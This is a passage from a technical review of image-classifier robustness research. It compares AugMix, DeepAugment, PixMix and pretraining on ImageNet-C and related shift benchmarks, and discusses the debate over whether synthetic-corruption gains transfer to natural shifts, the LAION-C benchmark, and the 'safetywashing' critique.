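Mintun, Kirillov and Xie argued in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (2021) that this precaution may not be enough. If AugMix blends a photograph with copies shifted sideways, the result looks much like motion blur, even though none of its operations blurs images.

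To measure such resemblances, they took a classifier trained with only standard augmentation and used its last hidden layer, which summarises each picture as a list of numbers $\hat f(x)$. They described any alteration $t$ by the average change it makes to these numbers:

$$f(t)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[\hat f(t(x))-\hat f(x)\big].$$

They then compared the average effect of a corruption with the closest of 100,000 alterations $a$ sampled from a training method:

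$$d=\min_a\big\|f(a)-\mathbb{E}_c[f(c)]\big\|.$$

They took the minimum because a network needs only a few similar examples. When they trained a network on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, its error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training pictures had impulse noise.

Mintun and colleagues trained networks with each of the 512 subsets of AugMix's nine operations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, networks whose training pictures were closer to the corruption tended to make fewer mistakes on it, with a rank correlation between distance and error above 0.6. The exceptions were brightness, pixelation and JPEG compression.

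They also built 30 new corruptions and kept the ten least like those in ImageNet-C, while matching ImageNet-C's overall difficulty for a normally trained network. AugMix's error was 49.2% on ImageNet-C and 52.4% on the new corruptions, while standard training gave 58.1% and 57.7%. AugMix's advantage shrank from 8.9 points to 5.3. In a similar comparison on CIFAR-10, AugMix's error rose from 11.1% to 16.0%, and its advantage shrank from 15.9 points to 11.1.

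The new corruptions do not seem harder in general, because five models that did not rely mainly on augmentation did not do consistently worse on them. ImageNet-C results can be misleading. For example, Patch Gaussian, which adds patches of Gaussian noise to training pictures, matched AugMix on ImageNet-C with an error of 49.3%, but its error on the new corruptions was 56.6%, barely better than standard training.

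By this measure, about a third of AugMix's gain comes from the similarity between its training augmentations and the test corruptions. This may overstate the share for ordinary use, because Mintun and colleagues deliberately chose new corruptions unlike the old ones. The remaining gain was also uneven across the ten new corruptions. Without two of them, blue noise and a checkerboard pattern, AugMix's lead on ImageNet was only about 3 points. Excluding the exact test corruptions from training was sensible, but it did not make the test independent of the training.

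### DeepAugment: pictures from a damaged network

Hendrycks and colleagues introduced DeepAugment alongside ImageNet-R. It passes the training images through two networks that each turn one picture into another, one designed to compress images and the other to increase their resolution. DeepAugment randomly damages each network, for example by setting some weights to zero or reversing their signs, and also distorts the signals passing between its layers. The resulting picture still shows the same object, but with distortions that depend on the picture's content as well as on the damage. Each network produces a distorted copy of the whole training set, and the classifier trains on both copies and the original photographs.

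DeepAugment reduced ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7 to 60.4. AugMix reached 65.3 in the same comparison, and the two together reached 53.6. Error on ImageNet-R, which includes paintings and toys, fell from 63.9% to 57.8% with DeepAugment and to 53.2% with both. Neither method trains on collections of such images, so the gains cannot come only from resemblance to the corruptions in ImageNet-C. Mintun and colleagues found that the combination had an error of 41.0% on ImageNet-C and 48.3% on their new corruptions, where it still had the lowest error of any augmentation they tested.

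DeepAugment's image-to-image network does not need to be trained. A variant called Noise2Net, which passes images through a small network with random weights, had 57.6% error on ImageNet-R, about the same as the original.

### PixMix: fractals and the claim to improve everything

Training that makes a classifier more robust can make it worse in other ways. In *PIXMIX* (2021), Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues report that training with only the resolution-increasing half of DeepAugment cut mCE from 78.2 to 65.4 but weakened out-of-distribution detection. They measure detection by the chance that a classifier gives a random unfamiliar picture a higher anomaly score than a random familiar one, so guessing gives 50%. That chance fell from 79.7% to 71.7%.

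Hendrycks and his colleagues designed PixMix to improve several measures of safety at once. It mixes training photographs with intricate pictures that belong to no class. They collected 14,230 fractals from the art website DeviantArt and 4,700 feature visualisations, which are images generated to produce a strong response from a chosen part of a network. PixMix starts with a training photograph, alters it half the time, and then performs up to four rounds of mixing. Each round combines the current image with either a newly altered copy of the photograph or a picture from the collection, by addition or multiplication. The label stays the same, so a toucan overlaid with a fractal is still labelled a toucan.

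PixMix cut mCE from 78.2 to 65.8 and clean error from 23.9% to 22.6%. Calibration error on ImageNet-C fell from 12.0% to 6.3%, and the detection score rose from 79.7% to 85.7%. On the new corruptions from Mintun and colleagues, PixMix cut error from 61.0% to 44.3%, while AugMix cut it to 56.5%. About three fifths of PixMix's improvement came from plasma noise, concentric waves and single-frequency noise, which all lay a pattern over the photograph, much as PixMix does. The objection about resemblance may therefore apply here too.

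Most of PixMix's gain in corruption robustness came from mixing altered copies of the same photograph. On CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with 100 classes, this mixing alone cut error on corrupted pictures from 50.0% with standard training to 34.1%. Adding fractals and visualisations lowered it further, to 30.5%. They mattered more for calibration, roughly halving the remaining calibration error from 15.5% to 8.1%.

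Hendrycks and colleagues call PixMix the first method to substantially improve all existing safety measures, and say the other augmentations fall below the baseline on some measures. Their own ImageNet results contradict the second claim. AugMix and AutoAugment beat the baseline in every column, including clean accuracy, and so does Noise2Net in a separate table. AugMix also beats the baseline on every CIFAR-100 measure. The opening comparison, which shows every rival falling below the baseline on at least one CIFAR-100 measure, omits AugMix.

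PixMix beat the baseline on every measure for all three datasets, whereas AugMix made out-of-distribution detection worse on CIFAR-10. PixMix's improvements were also usually larger than AugMix's. Its improvement in resistance to attack is hard to call substantial, however, since it still got 92.9% of attacked CIFAR-100 pictures wrong, compared with 96.8% for the baseline.

The comparison also put AugMix at a disadvantage. Hendrycks and colleagues trained it without the consistency loss, which needs at least three times as much memory per batch. In the earlier CIFAR-10-C experiment, removing that loss raised AugMix's error from 11.2% to 13.1%. PixMix's lead over AugMix with the loss is therefore uncertain.

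### Pretraining and an extra task

Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019) argued in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* that pretraining's benefit is to robustness and uncertainty estimates rather than accuracy. Other researchers had argued in 2018 that pretraining only speeds up learning, because networks trained from scratch eventually become just as accurate.

Their main experiment used adversarial pretraining. They shrank the ImageNet photographs to the size of CIFAR pictures and trained a network on attacked versions of them. The attacker could change each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, and could aim for any wrong answer. They then continued adversarial training on CIFAR-10 for five passes through the data. Accuracy under attack rose from 45.8% with adversarial training alone to 57.4%, while clean accuracy slipped from 87.3% to 87.1%. A network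 with ordinary training got every attacked picture wrong but had 96.0% clean accuracy, so adversarial training still lowered clean accuracy even with pretraining.

Pretraining without attacks, or with attacks aimed at a particular wrong label, gave no substantial benefit. Whether the model had seen similar objects during pretraining mattered much less than the kind of attack. When Hendrycks and colleagues removed 153 ImageNet classes related to CIFAR-10 from the pretraining data, accuracy under attack fell by only about one percentage point.

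Pretraining without attacks reduced calibration error from 6.4% to 2.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 13.3% to 3.6% on CIFAR-100. It also improved out-of-distribution detection, raising the score from 69.4% to 83.1% for CIFAR-100 but only from 71.8% to 73.9% for a small version of ImageNet.

Hendrycks and Mazeika later classed pretraining as a general advance that happens to help safety. That description fits the adversarial result poorly, because pretraining raised adversarial robustness by more than 11 points without improving clean accuracy.

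In *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2019) rotated each training picture by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and trained the network to predict the rotation as well as the class. The extra task needs no additional photographs, and it is self-supervised because the correct answer comes from the procedure rather than a human label. They reasoned that a network can recognise a zebra from its stripes, but must learn something about its shape to detect whether it is upside down.

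Adding rotation prediction to training raised average accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures from 72.3% to 76.9%, and clean accuracy from 94.7% to 95.5%. Accuracy rose by more than 11 points for Gaussian noise and for frosted-glass blur, but fell slightly for JPEG compression. Combined with adversarial training, the rotation task raised accuracy under attack from 44.8% to 50.4% and lowered clean accuracy from 84.2% to 83.5%. With TRADES, a stronger defence, it raised accuracy under attack by only 1.2 points. Rotation prediction did little harm to clean accuracy, but it helped much less than AugMix on corrupted pictures.

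### Comparing the gains

The three ImageNet papers all report a clean error of 23.9% for ResNet-50 under standard training, but their baseline mCEs are 80.6, 76.7 and 78.2. Differences in training code alone can cause this, as Hendrycks and colleagues found when another codebase gave them 80.6 instead of 76.7. Gains should therefore be measured against the baseline in the same paper's table. AugMix lowers mCE from 80.6 to 68.4, and comparing 68.4 with 76.7 instead would understate the improvement by about a third.

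*Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compares several training methods, including AugMix, Mixup, TrivialAugment (another method based on random operations) and a modern training recipe with stronger augmentation and better optimisation.

| Source | Training | Clean error (%) | mCE | Change in mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues, AugMix | Standard | 23.9 | 80.6 | |
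| | AugMix | 22.4 | 68.4 | −12.2 |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, DeepAugment | Standard | 23.9 | 76.7 | |
| | AugMix | 22.5 | 65.3 | −11.4 |
| | DeepAugment | 23.3 | 60.4 | −16.3 |
| | DeepAugment and AugMix | 24.2 | 53.6 | −23.1 |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, PixMix | Standard | 23.9 | 78.2 | |
| | AugMix without consistency loss | 22.8 | 71.0 | −7.2 |
| | PixMix | 22.6 | 65.8 | −12.4 |
| Yang and colleagues | Standard | 24.3 | 76.7 | |
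| | AugMix | 23.8 | 72.8 | −3.9 |
| | Mixup | 23.3 | 71.7 | −5.0 |
| | TrivialAugment | 23.3 | 70.3 | −6.4 |
| | Modern recipe | 19.3 | 66.5 | −10.2 |

AugMix's gain ranges from 3.9 to 12.2 points depending on who trained it and how, a spread as large as many of the differences between methods. The modern recipe beat AugMix in the 2026 comparison, but it also cut clean error by 5 points, so part of its lower mCE comes from better recognition in general. AugMix still works well as part of other methods. NoisyMix, which combines AugMix and its consistency loss with added noise, was the top method for corrupted CIFAR pictures on the RobustBench leaderboard, according to *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025).

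Yoo and Yoon (2025), in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, explain why augmentation helps without relying on the training pictures resembling the test pictures. They prove, under certain assumptions, that training on pictures all around an original makes the network's loss less sensitive to small changes in its weights, and that this tightens an upper bound on error under distribution shift. On CIFAR-100, AugMix produced many pictures close to the originals, PixMix produced few and DeepAugment almost none, although on ImageNet many of DeepAugment's pictures were close too. Closeness cannot be all that matters, because PixMix had lower error than AugMix on corrupted CIFAR-100 pictures in the PixMix paper, though that comparison used AugMix without its consistency loss.

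## Do better scores carry over to other conditions and to today's models?

A network that classifies pictures with artificial fog and noise more accurately will not necessarily do better on other unfamiliar pictures. Researchers disagreed in 2020 about whether such gains carry over, when most classifiers were trained on ImageNet alone. A second problem is that many newer models were trained on billions of web images, so pictures that were unfamiliar to a classifier in 2019 may be common in their training data.

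### The dispute over synthetic tests

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions. Some were synthetic shifts, in which a program alters the pictures, as in ImageNet-C, and others were natural shifts, which use unaltered pictures. The natural shifts included ImageNetV2 (a second ImageNet test set, collected in much the same way), ObjectNet (objects in varied scenes) and frames from videos.

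More accurate classifiers usually do better on shifted pictures too. Taori and colleagues therefore measured effective robustness, which is how far a classifier $f$ exceeds the score that its ordinary accuracy predicts:

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)).$$

Here $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is accuracy on the standard test set and $\mathrm{acc}_2$ is accuracy on the shifted one. The function $\beta$ gives the shifted accuracy that classifiers with a given standard accuracy usually have. Taori and colleagues estimated it from 78 classifiers without special robustness training, by fitting a straight line to the log-odds of the two accuracies. If classifiers with 76% standard accuracy usually have 64% shifted accuracy, a classifier with 76% and 67% has an effective robustness of 3 points.

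A method can raise effective robustness ($\rho$) and still be useless if it lowers both accuracies. On one set of video frames, adversarially trained networks had an average $\rho$ of 6.7 points, yet adversarial training lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on those frames by 8.5 points on average.

Robustness to synthetic corruptions was only weakly related to robustness on ImageNetV2. Among classifiers with special training or extra data, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness to corruptions and −0.05 with effective robustness to attacks. Only larger training sets helped on several natural shifts, and they did so inconsistently. The best model trained on more data reduced the loss of accuracy on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 points, but a network trained on 300 million images showed no benefit.

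Taori and colleagues summarise this as "little to no transfer" in many cases, but their detailed results are more mixed. The correlation with corruption robustness was 0.06 for ObjectNet and 0.02 for ImageNet-A, but between 0.50 and 0.65 for the video tests. But these correlations don't show that training on a corruption helps with video. A network trained on changes in colour saturation lost 1 point of accuracy when the saturation changed, while an ordinary network lost 12. On video frames, it lost 18 points and the ordinary network lost 19.

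### The reply, with new kinds of shift

In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks and colleagues responded to an early version of this work. Besides ImageNet-R, they built three tests that separate kinds of shift:

- **Blur.** They collected 1,000 photographs from Flickr by searching for the name of an object plus the word "blurry".
- **Storefronts.** Networks learned to recognise 20 types of business from Google StreetView pictures taken in North America in 2019. The tests changed the country to France, the year to 2017 or 2018, or the camera to an older one.
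- **Clothing.** Networks learned to label garments, and the tests changed the garment's size in the picture, how much of it was hidden, the viewpoint or the zoom. The score is mean average precision, which rewards ranking the right labels above the wrong ones.

The table shows some of the results, along with those for ImageNet-C and ImageNet-A. Lower is better in the first four columns of figures, and higher is better in the last two. The clothing column is an average over the eight shifted tests.

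| Network | ImageNet-C (mCE) | Real blur (error, %) | ImageNet-R (error, %) | French storefronts (error, %) | Clothing (precision, %) | ImageNet-A (accuracy, %) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7 | 58.7 | 63.9 | 56.7 | 55.1 | 2.2 |
| with AugMix | 65.3 | 54.4 | 58.9 | 55.4 | 57.3 | 3.8 |
| with DeepAugment | 60.4 | 54.2 | 57.8 | 59.1 | 56.3 | 3.5 |
| with both | 53.6 | 51.7 | 53.2 | – | – | 3.9 |
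| with ten times more labelled data | 65.8 | 54.8 | 62.8 | – | 58.3 | 11.4 |
| ResNet-152, a larger network | 69.3 | 54.3 | 58.7 | – | 57.1 | 6.1 |

Augmentation clearly helped with renditions and real blur. AugMix and DeepAugment together cut average error on ImageNet-C's four blurs from 65% to 45%, but cut error on real blurry photographs by only 7 points. Results on the artificial blurs matched the direction of the change but overstated the gain almost threefold. They support a weaker claim than Hendrycks and colleagues' conclusion that ImageNet-C is a "controlled and systematic proxy for real-world robustness". The blur results also don't show whether artificial snow or noise resembles the real thing, and with 1,000 photographs the small differences between AugMix, DeepAugment and extra data could be chance.

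When classifying photos of storefronts, ResNet-50 had an error rate of 27.2% on pictures similar to its training data and 56.7% on pictures from France. No augmentation changed that gap much. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that French buildings and shop designs look different, and distorting textures and colours doesn't teach a network those designs. Using pictures from an older camera or earlier years made little difference to the error rate, and the researchers found no consistent visible sign of either change.

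The gains on clothing pictures mostly reflect better performance in general. AugMix raised precision by 2.2 points on the shifted pictures and by 2.8 points on the familiar ones. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that only performance on familiar pictures seemed to matter for clothing, as Taori and colleagues would have predicted.

### ImageNet-A and the choice of network

Augmentation only slightly improved accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that had fooled ResNet-50. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks and colleagues found that AugMix raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 2.17% to 3.8%, while adversarial training lowered it to 1.68%. CutMix, which pastes part of one training picture into another, was the best augmentation, at 7.3%. Pretraining on about 14 million labelled images gave 11.4%. Even training on four fifths of ImageNet-A left accuracy on the remaining fifth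 below 2%.

Changing the network helped more. Res2Net, a modified ResNet that processes features at several scales within each block, reached 14.6% at about the size of ResNet-50 and 22.4% in a larger version. DeiT-base, a vision transformer, reached 28.2%, although its training also included strong augmentation. Hendrycks and colleagues took this as a sign that better architectures are a promising way to improve robustness.

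However, the filter favours new architectures, because a retrained ResNet-50 probably shares more of the original's mistakes than a different network does. The poor result for augmentation still shows that a large gain on ImageNet-C can leave other failures almost unchanged.

### What survives on each side

In the published version of their paper, Taori and colleagues added ImageNet-R and DeepAugment to their tests. They confirmed that DeepAugment with AugMix gave ResNet-50 an effective robustness of 10.2 points on ImageNet-R. Among methods that used neither adversarial training nor extra data, robustness to corruptions correlated with robustness to renditions at 0.76. But DeepAugment gave no effective robustness on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet.

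Synthetic training can therefore help with natural shifts, and Hendrycks and colleagues were right to reject the strong claim that it cannot. Taori and colleagues are more careful in their published paper, where they say only that current methods rarely help. A good ImageNet-C score does not show that a model is robust in general. Augmentation helps when the shift mainly affects texture and fine detail, as with blur and many renditions, but it helps little when the objects themselves or their surroundings differ. Both groups recommend testing on several shifts. Taori and colleagues' demand that researchers control for ordinary accuracy also holds up well, since the clothing results are misleading without it.

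### When the training data come from the web

A much larger training set cut error on ImageNet-R by more than half. Hendrycks and colleagues tested a ResNeXt-101, a larger relative of ResNet-50, that was first trained on about a billion Instagram pictures with their hashtags. Its error was 24.2%, compared with 57.5% for the same network without that training.

Instagram, unlike ImageNet, has plenty of drawings, toys and tattoos. Hendrycks and colleagues could not see the training pictures, so they could not say whether ImageNet-R was a distribution shift for this network. They noted that pretraining on the 14 million images of ImageNet-21K, a more controlled comparison, had hardly helped. This is reasonable evidence that renditions in the Instagram data mattered, but not proof, because the Instagram set was also about 70 times larger than ImageNet-21K.

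*The Many Faces of Robustness* says in its abstract that the new augmentation method outperforms models pretrained with 1,000 times more labelled data. This is true on ImageNet-C for ResNeXt-101, which had an mCE of 44.5 with DeepAugment and AugMix, against 51.7 with Instagram pretraining, but the smaller ResNet-50 with both augmentations didn't beat the Instagram model. On ImageNet-R, Instagram pretraining did better, with an error of 24.2% against 47.9% for augmentation. The gap was wider on ImageNet-A, where accuracy was 45.4% with Instagram pretraining and 11.5% with augmentation.

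The same doubt applies to CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in 2021 and trained on 400 million images paired with text. CLIP did much better on the older robustness tests than classifiers trained on ImageNet. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue that this may be because the test images differed less from CLIP's training images, rather than because CLIP handles unfamiliar images better. They cite evidence, including *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, that tests based on artistic style overlap with LAION-400M, a public collection of web images.

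They extend the argument to ImageNet-C. Searching LAION for the names of its corruptions and related ideas, they easily found noisy, blurred, snowy and heavily compressed pictures. Models trained on LAION were therefore trained on some pictures with this kind of damage, but the search doesn't show how often, or how much of their accuracy depends on it. This makes ImageNet-C scores much harder to interpret for models trained on the web than for networks trained only on ImageNet, to which the corruptions are about as unfamiliar as they were in 2019. Researchers can still use ImageNet-C to compare training methods on ImageNet-only networks, as Yang and colleagues did in 2026. The RobustBench leaderboard also ranks methods on corrupted CIFAR pictures.

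### LAION-C: distortions that are rare online

Li and colleagues (a different group from the one that cropped the ImageNet-A photographs) built a replacement from distortions so artificial that they should be rare even on the web. There are six, each with five severities:

- **Mosaic** replaces each tile of the picture with another photograph of similar colour.
- **Glitched** shifts blocks of the picture sideways and separates the colour channels.
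- **Vertical lines** redraws the picture as short, bent strokes.
- **Geometric shapes** covers it with circles, squares and stars.
- **Stickers** covers it with small patches of other photographs.
- **Luminance checkerboard** brightens and darkens alternate squares.

They applied these to 4,368 ImageNet validation photographs, producing 131,040 test pictures. To make it practical to compare models with people, they merged ImageNet's classes into 16 broad ones, such as "dog", "boat" and "tool", so random guessing would be right about 6% of the time.

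The LAION-C paper gives two measurements to support its claim that LAION-C is less familiar than ImageNet-C. One is the Fréchet inception distance, which compares two sets of pictures using a network's internal features. The distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C. Models also do worse on LAION-C. Neither measurement is conclusive, because a more destructive distortion would raise the distance and lower the scores even if it were common online. The unusual design of the distortions is better evidence.

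Nineteen volunteers each classified 600 pictures in a darkened room. They saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to choose a class. Each person saw only two of the six distortions, so the "best human" scores below come from different people.

| Accuracy (%) | All | Mosaic | Glitched | Vertical lines | Shapes | Stickers | Checkerboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average human | 47.0 | 50.8 | 71.0 | 43.6 | 34.3 | 29.1 | 53.1 |
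| Best human | 55.2 | 58.0 | 78.7 | 55.3 | 40.4 | 35.7 | 63.4 |
| EVA-G, pretrained on 30 million images | 67.5 | 48.8 | 70.8 | 53.6 | 81.0 | 53.4 | 97.2 |
| ViT-L, pretrained as part of CLIP | 57.8 | 52.6 | 68.2 | 49.8 | 55.4 | 22.4 | 98.6 |
| GPT-4o | 54.1 | 42.8 | 65.1 | 45.4 | 54.2 | 36.5 | 80.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.2 | 34.9 | 46.2 | 37.0 | 60.9 | 38.1 | 84.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 19.9 | 28.0 | 20.8 | 18.8 | 21.2 | 7.0 | 23.4 |

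The best models now recognise distorted pictures at least as well as people do. EVA-G, a very large vision transformer, beat the best human score by 12 points overall. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, general-purpose models that are now several generations old, beat the average person, but ResNet-50 scored far below people even with a modern training recipe.

The models did not become robust in the way people are. At the highest severity, stickers hide about 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues think that models then rely on the visible background. This probably raises their scores here, although relying on backgrounds misled classifiers on ImageNet-A. Models and people also make different mistakes. Li and colleagues measured how often models and people were right or wrong on the same pictures, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The values ranged from about 0.15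 to 0.45, no higher than in earlier work with older models.

LAION-C is hard but not impossible. After Li and colleagues trained one large transformer on images with the same distortions, its average accuracy rose from about 57% to about 88%. Because such training can raise scores this much, they ask others not to train on the test distortions. Hendrycks and Dietterich made the same request for ImageNet-C.

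Pretraining on web data alone doesn't guarantee a good score. Two vision transformers of similar size had almost identical accuracy on clean ImageNet images, 85.5% and 85.4%. The one pretrained on ImageNet-21K scored 47.1% on LAION-C, while the one pretrained on two billion LAION images scored 36.4%. The LAION-pretrained model divides images into larger patches, which may explain the difference.

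### Robustness or general capability?

Hendrycks later questioned whether tests like these measure safety. He contributed the idea for *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) and was its senior author. The paper examines whether supposed safety tests mostly track how capable a model is. It uses "safetywashing" to mean presenting a general improvement in capability as progress on safety, which Hendrycks and Mazeika's rule about capabilities was meant to prevent.

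Ren and colleagues combined language models' scores on many ability tests into a single capability score, and used ImageNet accuracy as the score for image classifiers. They ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and calculated the correlation between the rankings. They treat correlations under 40% as low. For comparison, they note that scores on the math sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, have a correlation of 81.5%.

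| Test of image classifiers | Correlation with ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 97.9% |
| Resistance to gradient-based attacks | −41.8% |
| Calibration, by root-mean-square error | 15.2% |
| Calibration, by Brier score | 98.5% |

ImageNet-A therefore ranks classifiers almost exactly as ordinary accuracy does. Ren and colleagues suggest that it may have captured something distinct in earlier models but no longer does. By contrast, more accurate classifiers tended to be less resistant to attacks. Whether calibration scores follow accuracy depends on the measure. The Brier score, the average squared gap between predicted probabilities and the right answer, also improves with accuracy, but root-mean-square calibration error, which the AugMix experiments used, mostly does not.

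The main results do not cover ImageNet-C or ImageNet-R. LAION-C provides limited evidence about corruptions. Li and colleagues list ImageNet and LAION-C accuracy for 16 classifiers, and the rank correlation calculated from those scores is 0.96. The sample is small, and mixing old networks with much larger new ones raises the correlation. Still, performance on an unfamiliar test evidently can depend on a model's capability.

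Robustness can improve without greater capability, even when the two are highly correlated across models. DeepAugment and AugMix together greatly reduced ResNet-50's mCE without making it more accurate on clean photographs. Taori and colleagues put that network's effective robustness on ImageNet-C at 14.2 points, slightly more than the 13.3 for a ResNet-50 trained directly on four of the test's corruptions. Ren and colleagues accept this point and cite the AugMix, DeepAugment and PixMix papers as examples of safety progress that did not depend on greater capability.

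Ren and colleagues object to how people use the tests. Researchers have had the relative mCE since 2019, but Ren and colleagues say that later work shifted towards measures more closely tied to capability, and they cite the CLIP paper as an example. They doubt that asking researchers to hold the network fixed will work once a test becomes popular, because using a more capable model raises the score more easily. They also argue that safety researchers should put less effort into problems that larger models are likely to solve anyway. By that standard, ImageNet-A is a poor target for new safety work.
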